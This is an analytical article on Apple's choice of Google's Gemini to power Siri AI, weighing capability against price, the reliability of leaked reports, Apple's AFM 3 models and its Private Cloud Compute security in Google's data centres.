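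In the last sentence, the companies promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". Bloomberg had been more specific in November, reporting in a passage quoted by Gruber that the model would run on Apple's own servers, which would keep users' data "walled off from Google's infrastructure". The companies did not repeat that detail in January, and in June Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple kept the promise as worded, because Private Cloud Compute is a set of software and protections rather than a place, but anyone who took it to mean only Apple's own buildings would have been wrong.

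The companies named no rivals, criteria or price, and "multi-year" is their only indication of how long the agreement lasts. The next day, *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) listed the price and duration among many unanswered questions. *Apple Turns to Google’s Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence*, in the long-running Apple newsletter TidBITS, called the announcement "remarkably understated" and suggested that Apple was embarrassed at having failed to match the leading companies' models. That might explain the brevity, though companies often keep a supplier's price confidential anyway.

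### What Apple told investors

The joint statement doesn't explicitly say that Apple chose Google because of capability. Cook made that connection on 29 January, on Apple's quarterly call with financial analysts. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how Apple had made its decision, and whether it could share revenue with Google as it does in search. According to Snell's *This is Tim* (2026), a transcript of the call, Cook repeated the phrase about the most capable foundation almost word for word and said Apple was not releasing details of the arrangement.

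Another analyst asked whether the partnership would affect Apple's plans for its private cloud. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, also declined to discuss the arrangement, but said Apple generally used both its own and other companies' data centres. Cook told a third analyst to think of the new Siri's technology as "a collaboration with Google", and said Apple would independently continue "to do some of our own stuff".

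Later calls added little about the choice. In April, an analyst asked how Apple was balancing the partnership with its own work on models. Cook said that Apple was investing more, that the collaboration was "going well" and that he was also happy with Apple's independent work (Six Colors, 2026). In July, asked about Siri's costs, he said that Apple used "some third-party cloud" as well as its own data centres (Snell, *One last time, this is Tim*, 2026). This was consistent with the expansion Apple had announced in June, but Cook did not say how Siri's work was divided between the two.

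Cook and Parekh "seldom answer" analysts' questions, according to TidBITS's *Apple’s Q3 2026 Earnings*, so Apple's silence about its criteria isn't a sign that it has something particular to hide. On the January call, Parekh also refused to say what share of Apple's devices could run Apple Intelligence.

### Capability or price?

Apple's judgement may have changed as the models improved. Claude reportedly did best in the tests that Bloomberg described in June 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. TidBITS thought that release showed Google could be fully competitive, and Kahn and Nolan ranked the new models among the most capable on the market. By January, Apple could sincerely have believed that Google's technology was the best, even if it had preferred Claude a few months earlier.

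This could explain the wording in January but not the choice, because Apple and Google were reportedly close to an agreement before Gemini 3 came out. The custom model might have overtaken Claude earlier, during the autumn tests, but Gurman still rated Anthropic's model higher on 2 November. In late January, two months after Gemini 3 came out, he still attributed the outcome to price.

The phrase may simply be promotional. Cook often uses superlatives, and on the January call he described Apple's products as "far and away the best platforms in the world for AI". Two companies announcing a partnership would also be unlikely to say that one of them had been cheaper. US courts often treat vague praise like this as puffery, a boast that no reasonable investor would rely on, so the phrase carried little legal risk.

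Promotional language can still be true, but it is weak evidence if Apple would have used it whether it chose Gemini for capability or for price. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Apple would use such a phrase if it chose on capability, and an 80% chance if it chose on price. A reader who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the chance that capability decided it from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The percentages are invented, but the change will be similarly small whenever the two chances are close.

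Apple may also have meant that Gemini was the most capable of the models it could afford, adapt freely and run inside Private Cloud Compute. If Claude was too expensive, Gemini could be that model even if Claude was better. Gurman's later description of the Google partnership as "the only viable one" fits this interpretation.

Price may not have been Apple's only requirement. Mudassir, the Cambridge lecturer who spoke to Fortune, thought guarantees about privacy and intellectual property might have favoured Google. TidBITS considered Google the more stable partner because it was profitable and had worked with Apple for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions. Anthropic was attracting customers despite its losses, though. A reader commenting on the article quoted a Bloomberg report that its annualised revenue had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025.

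This interpretation could justify almost any choice, because Apple set the requirements. People also don't ordinarily count price as part of capability, so if price ruled Claude out, Apple left out the most important qualification. Still, this interpretation fits the most evidence. It doesn't require Gurman to be wrong about the tests, or Apple to have said something it knew to be false.

### Gruber's case for letting price decide

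The day after Gurman's newsletter of 2 November, Gruber responded to it by praising Apple for making technical excellence a priority. Some readers objected that, according to the same newsletter, Apple had passed over the better model because of money. Gruber replied that Gemini and Anthropic's models were almost equally good, while Siri was far behind; he thought it trailed the leading models by at least two generations. Apple could therefore insist on a very good model and still choose between two of them on price.

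Suppose, using invented scores, that Siri gets 30 out of 100, Gemini 85 and Claude 87. Suppose also that Gemini costs $1 billion a year and Claude $1.5 billion, the lowest price reported for it. Moving from Siri to Gemini would add 55 points at about $18 million each, while moving from Gemini to Claude would add 2 more at $250 million each. Apple could reasonably decide that those 2 points weren't worth another $500 million a year and still describe Gemini as far more capable than its own technology. If Apple meant "most capable" in comparison with its own models, its account and Gurman's don't conflict.

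The argument depends on the two models being about equally good at Siri's work. Gruber had judged them as chatbots, where a small difference in quality may hardly matter, but it matters more for a request with several steps. In the earlier four-step example, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 97% would raise the success rate of the whole request from 81% to about 89%, which users might well notice. Without Apple's test results, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the gap was that large.

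### How reliable are the sources?

Sworn testimony is the strongest kind of evidence here, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and opposing lawyers can confront them with emails. But Cue and Pichai testified in April and May 2025, mainly about chatbot add-ons and search. Nobody is known to have testified about Apple's final choice of an underlying model.

Apple's and Google's official statements are excellent evidence that the agreement exists, since a false claim would be quickly exposed. They are much weaker evidence of Apple's reasons for choosing Gemini, because Apple decides which reasons to mention.

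Almost everything known about the rivals' test results and prices comes from unnamed sources, who can't be held to account in public. Bloomberg's sources have a good record on the main events. It reported the agreement two months before the companies announced it, and Federighi later confirmed that Apple does not use the models Google offers its own customers. The sources clearly knew about the deal, but they may not have known why Apple made it. Many people at both companies would have known that a contract was coming, but far fewer would have heard the executives weigh price against quality. The announcement also let outsiders check the reports of a deal, but nothing comparable has let them check the reported reasons for it.

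People who talk to reporters usually have a motive, even if it is only annoyance at a decision. The table lists who might have gained from the main leaks, but the sources remain unknown.

| Claim from unnamed people | Outlet | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wanted a steeply rising fee | Bloomberg | Apple, which was still negotiating |
| Anthropic had the better model | Bloomberg | Anthropic, or Apple staff who preferred Claude |
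| Google would charge about $1 billion a year | Bloomberg | Apple, which seems to have got a bargain |
| OpenAI chose not to supply a custom model | Financial Times | OpenAI, which seems not to have lost |
| Apple can make smaller models from Gemini | The Information | Apple, which seems less dependent on Google |

Gurman's account of the final choice doesn't clearly favor any of the companies. Anthropic would like the part about quality but not the suggestion that it asked for too much. Google would prefer to have won on merit, and Apple would rather not seem to have settled for the cheaper model. This makes it a little less likely that one company invented the whole story, though an employee with a grievance could still have exaggerated it.

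The details also have fewer independent sources than they appear to. When the companies announced the agreement, Bloomberg Government repeated Bloomberg's earlier figure of about $1 billion a year. Kahn and Nolan also attributed the figure to Bloomberg, and TidBITS attributed it to Gurman, so all three count as one report.

The Financial Times had its own source for the contract's rough value, and The Information had one for Apple's right to make smaller models from Gemini. Neither publication is known to have confirmed that Claude did better in Apple's tests or that Apple rejected it because of Anthropic's price. Even separate reports may share a source, because one person can talk to several journalists.

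Details also change as outlets repeat them. TidBITS wrote that Apple would pay roughly $1 billion for access to Gemini but left out "a year", which changes the total cost considerably. Kahn and Nolan misquoted the joint statement's "careful evaluation" as "careful consideration", which no longer suggests that Apple ran tests.

### The prediction that the deal would stay secret

One of Gurman's predictions was wrong. In the newsletter of 2 November 2025, as quoted by Daring Fireball, he wrote, "I don't expect either company to ever discuss this partnership publicly." Bloomberg's news story three days later more cautiously called it "unlikely to be promoted publicly". Apple and Google announced the partnership together on 12 January, and Cook discussed it with analysts before the end of the month.

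Gruber at first found the secrecy odd, because Apple already named ChatGPT openly as a partner and had mentioned Gemini as a possible add-on. By 5 November he could see why it might suit both companies. Siri would probably refuse some requests that Google's Gemini app accepted, and neither company would have to explain the difference if customers didn't know the two were related. Apple could also change suppliers later without telling anyone.

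The failed prediction casts only limited doubt on Gurman's other reporting, because he presented it as his own expectation, not as something his sources had told him. Bloomberg's news story is a little harder to excuse, since it said without qualification that Apple would treat Google as a "behind-the-scenes technology supplier". Its sources may have misjudged Apple's intentions, or Apple may have changed its plans once the partnership was no longer a secret. Either way, Gurman's reports of what Apple had already done deserve more trust than his forecasts.

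Bloomberg was more accurate about how Apple would treat Google after the announcement. On the July 2026 call, Cook talked at length about "Siri AI", Apple's name for the new assistant, without mentioning Google. John Ternus, who had succeeded Cook as chief executive, also left Google out of his statement on the next quarter's results, which Apple (2026) published on 2 November. He listed "the all-new Siri AI" among the company's products for the holiday season.

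## What has the finished product shown about the choice?

On 8 June 2026 Apple presented Siri AI and published a technical account of the models behind it. The account describes where each model runs and roughly what Google contributed, so readers can use it to check some of what unnamed people told reporters in 2025. Apple did not compare its models with Claude or with OpenAI's, so the account does not show which candidate was best.

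### The five new models

The third generation of the Apple Foundation Models has five members, according to Apple.

| Model | Main work | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | General text and image tasks | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Expressive voices, dictation | Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Everyday server requests | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
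| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Creating and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools | Private Cloud Compute, on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud |

Core Advanced, the larger device model, has 20 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 40 gigabytes, far more than a phone's working memory. Apple therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage, alongside the user's photos and apps, and loads only the parameters that a request needs. Other models of this type select a new group of parameters for every word they generate. Flash storage is too slow for that, so Core Advanced selects a group when it processes the prompt and changes it only occasionally. Apple's own researchers developed the technique, so the company was still doing original work on models after it turned to Google.

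Amar Subramanya, Apple's head of AI, told journalists on launch day that Apple had trained the first four models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", meaning Google's most advanced ones (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*). This is distillation, and it supports The Information's earlier report that Apple had the right to make smaller models from Gemini. Apple also trained its models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud.

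The origin of Cloud Pro is less clear. Subramanya left it out of his remark about refining and said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) described the new Siri as running on a custom Gemini model. Apple says it specialised all its new models from a common foundation, which suggests that Cloud Pro is not just Gemini under another name. But Apple has not said who built that foundation, or how large Cloud Pro is. The 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that Bloomberg described in November 2025 could be Cloud Pro, an ancestor of it, or a model that Apple used only to train the others.

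Craig Federighi played down Google's role. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," he told the journalists. He said Apple did not use the Gemini app's code, any model that Google deploys to its customers, or Google's way of deploying those models. He did not rule out a Gemini model that Google made only for Apple, so his account doesn't contradict Stan's description.

Federighi also said that Google Search was not the foundation of Siri's knowledge. For current events, Siri uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service, which he said the company had spent several years building. His remark makes it unlikely that Google's search index was an important reason for Apple's choice, though the index would have been useful to Apple.

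### Apple's own tests

Apple's in-house graders judged the models' answers on truthfulness, presentation and how well they followed instructions. In side-by-side tests, the graders saw answers from a new model and the one it replaced, and chose the better answer. The last column of the table shows the remainder, presumably ties.

| Model and task | Preferred new | Preferred old | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
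| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

Excluding ties, graders preferred the new Cloud model's text in 88% of cases and the new Core model's in 66%, so the improvement was much larger on the servers than on the device. Listeners rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5 on average, up from 3.87. The rating rose more for casual language, such as a text message read aloud, from 3.82 to 4.24.

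In a second kind of test, graders scored each answer separately. Overall satisfaction with Cloud was about 36% higher than with its predecessor, and Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than Cloud on text and 14% higher on mathematics. These are relative figures, and Apple did not publish the scores behind them. For example, if graders had been satisfied with 70% of Cloud's answers, a 10% improvement would mean they were satisfied with 77% of Cloud Pro's.

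These tests included no other company's models, and Apple's old models were easy to improve on. Subramanya's remark about Cloud Pro is the only comparison with Gemini that Apple has offered, and he gave no numbers.

Apple could have measured how much Google helped by training two otherwise identical models, one with Gemini's outputs and one without, and having the graders compare them, but it has published no such experiment. When it released these results, Apple said a later technical report would include results from benchmarks, which are standard tests also used on other companies' models.

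### Siri in Google's data centres

Cloud Pro, the most capable model, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, although Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that the Gemini model would run on Apple's own servers. A few days before the launch, The Information reported that the new Siri would use NVIDIA chips (Mendes, 2026, *Report details Apple’s plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri*), and Apple then confirmed Cloud Pro's chips and location. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, a software vice president at Apple, said the company had wanted NVIDIA's latest technology.

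Apple's System Orchestrator software routes each request to a model based on how hard the request is and how much personal information it needs. The phone should be able to handle a request to set a timer. The question about when to pick up Mom from the airport takes several steps, so it might go to Cloud Pro. If it does, the relevant parts of her message would be processed on a server in a Google data center.

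Apple's main protection there is confidential computing. The processor encrypts the data in its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a record of the software it is running. The user's phone checks that record, as it does with Apple's own servers, and would refuse to use a server if someone at Google had altered the software to save people's requests.

This depends on the chips correctly reporting what software is running, and researchers have bypassed such protections before. Apple says it therefore does not rely on confidential computing alone. For the components that could do the most harm, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must verify the software, so a flaw in one supplier's chip would not be enough to make the phone trust altered software. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered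 one. The software that first reads incoming data runs in isolation from the rest, and the encryption keys stay in a separate virtual machine.

Google and NVIDIA have confirmed the basic arrangement. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two Google engineers, wrote that the companies had built a serving platform on Google Cloud to meet Apple's requirements. This helps explain how Federighi could say that Apple doesn't use Google's means of deploying models while running one in Google's data centres. NVIDIA said the chips are from its Blackwell generation.

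These statements all come from companies that took part. Outsiders can check some of them, because Apple promised to publish all the software that runs on the servers, along with research tools, and to give security researchers access to live machines in a special research mode. Researchers can look for code that stores or leaks data. They can't inspect every machine in Google's data centres, so they still have to trust the chips' signatures and Apple's hardware record. The favourable review by Trail of Bits dates from 2024 and covers only the original system, which ran on Apple's chips.

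Apple also said in June that the Google servers would get the full set of protections gradually over the summer, so people who tried the early versions of Siri AI may have had weaker protection than the finished design offers.

In 2025 Apple reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for models that could run on its own servers. Since it has now moved to Google's cloud, it evidently cared more about controlling the software than about owning the servers. Claude or an OpenAI model could in principle have run in another company's data centre on similar terms, but Google owned both the model and the cloud, so Apple could arrange everything with one supplier. That gives some support to Hamza Mudassir's suggestion that Google's cloud helped it win, although Apple may have decided to use the cloud only after choosing Gemini.

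### A September release

Apple released the new Siri, called Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, a year after it agreed to test Google's model and eight months after the companies announced their partnership. Unnamed sources had expected the release in spring, about half a year earlier, but Apple had publicly promised only that it would come in 2026. Choosing an existing model did not lead to a quick release, though the reported test results don't indicate whether Claude would have been faster.

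Apple still calls the product a beta. Gizmodo reported that it worked only in English at first and that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October. Apple had added all five by 27 October, according to a headline linked in MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026). Apple also said in October that Siri AI would come to some older Apple TV models.

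Siri AI was not available in the European Union at launch, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). On its *macOS 27* page, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets competition rules for the largest technology platforms, for Siri AI's absence from iPhones and iPads there. Apple has an interest in that dispute, which has no obvious connection with its choice of Google.

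Early reviewers mostly liked the new Siri, though the three cited here were judging unfinished software. *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (Bhutani, 2026) tested the first beta against Google's assistant in June and called it imperfect but "off to a solid start". A month later, *iOS 27 preview* (Smith, 2026) found it practical but plain. *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) was more enthusiastic after a month of use.

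Federico Viticci, the editor of MacStories, judged the models separately from the product, which is more relevant to Apple's choice. In July he predicted that the new Siri would probably be a huge success (Viticci, 2026, *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*). By the time of the release, he still praised the product but found its models "subpar compared to the competition" (Viticci, 2026, *iOS and iPadOS 27*). He could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything harder than a simple factual question. He valued Siri because it is built into the phone, has access to personal information and can act in the user's apps.

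Apple would have had all three of those advantages with Claude too. Viticci's review therefore fits John Gruber's argument that a very good model was enough and that Apple could choose between two of them on price. It fits less well with the claim that Gemini was "the most capable foundation", unless much of Gemini's ability was lost in Apple's smaller models. Viticci supports his claim that Apple's models are far behind on benchmarks with a link to a Reddit post about a cloud model's score, which is thin evidence. The post may also be about the ordinary Cloud model, whereas Subramanya compared Cloud Pro with Gemini.

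Reviewers can't try a Siri built with Claude, so even a thorough review can show only whether Google's technology was good enough. Apple also hasn't published response times or the cost of each request, both of which it would have had to weigh when comparing the candidates.

### Is Gemini a stopgap?

In November 2025 Bloomberg described Gemini as a temporary solution until Apple's own models were good enough. Its unnamed sources said Apple hoped to have a trillion-parameter model ready as early as 2026, but Apple has not announced one. Apple doesn't disclose the size of its server models, so one of them could be that large, but Google helped make all five.

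For much of Siri's work, Apple may move away from Gemini more gradually than the word "stopgap" suggests. Four of the five models are already Apple's, run on Apple's chips and don't need Gemini to answer a request. Apple depends on Google for these four mainly when it trains the next version, and it could reduce that dependence a little with each generation.

Recent reports are more about improving Siri than about replacing Google. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), Gurman wrote in November that John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, had pressed Federighi to speed up the company's AI plans and was frustrated by its lack of urgency. Reece expected the Gemini licence to help Apple leap forward in 2027, which assumes the partnership will continue. Later that month, according to Charlton (2026) in *Gurman*, Gurman reported that layoffs in the Siri group had affected people working on its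 older infrastructure, not on the newer AI systems. That makes a return to the old Siri even less likely, but gives little indication of who will supply the next model.

ChatGPT remains available to users as an add-on, and Apple was reportedly testing Claude for the same role in May, but Apple still chooses the underlying model.

### Does Google now have leverage over Apple?

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, has argued that Apple handed leverage to a rival by building Siri on Google's technology. Google, whose phones compete with the iPhone, could ask for a much higher price when the contract comes up for renewal. It could also reserve its best models for its own products for a few months, which would leave Siri always slightly behind.

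Apple reportedly has the rights to adapt Gemini and train smaller models from it, which would leave it less dependent on Google than if it paid for every answer from a model that only Google can run. If Google raised its price, Apple could keep running the four smaller models while it looked for another supplier, provided the contract lets it keep them. The models would slowly go out of date, but Siri wouldn't stop working immediately.

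The answer is weaker for Cloud Pro, which was made with help from Google's technology and runs in Google's data centres. It uses NVIDIA chips, which other cloud companies also offer, so it should be easier to move than a model built for Google's own chips. But Apple and Google designed its security system together, and that system relies partly on Google's Titan security chip, so Apple would have to rebuild and retest some of it elsewhere.

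Cloud Pro may also become more important. According to MacDailyNews, Gurman reported in November that Apple is exploring a Siri that can take on continuing jobs and work towards a goal without a new command at each step. Apple built Cloud Pro for this kind of task. If a user asks Siri to watch Mom's flight for delays, and Siri checks every ten minutes for five hours, one request becomes 30. Apple could give the routine checks to a smaller model, but it would still need Cloud Pro to decide what to do about a delay.

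A quarrel over Siri could also hurt Google by endangering its search agreement with Apple, especially now that the court requires Google's default agreements to expire every year. The search agreement is presumably worth far more to Google than Apple's fee for Gemini.
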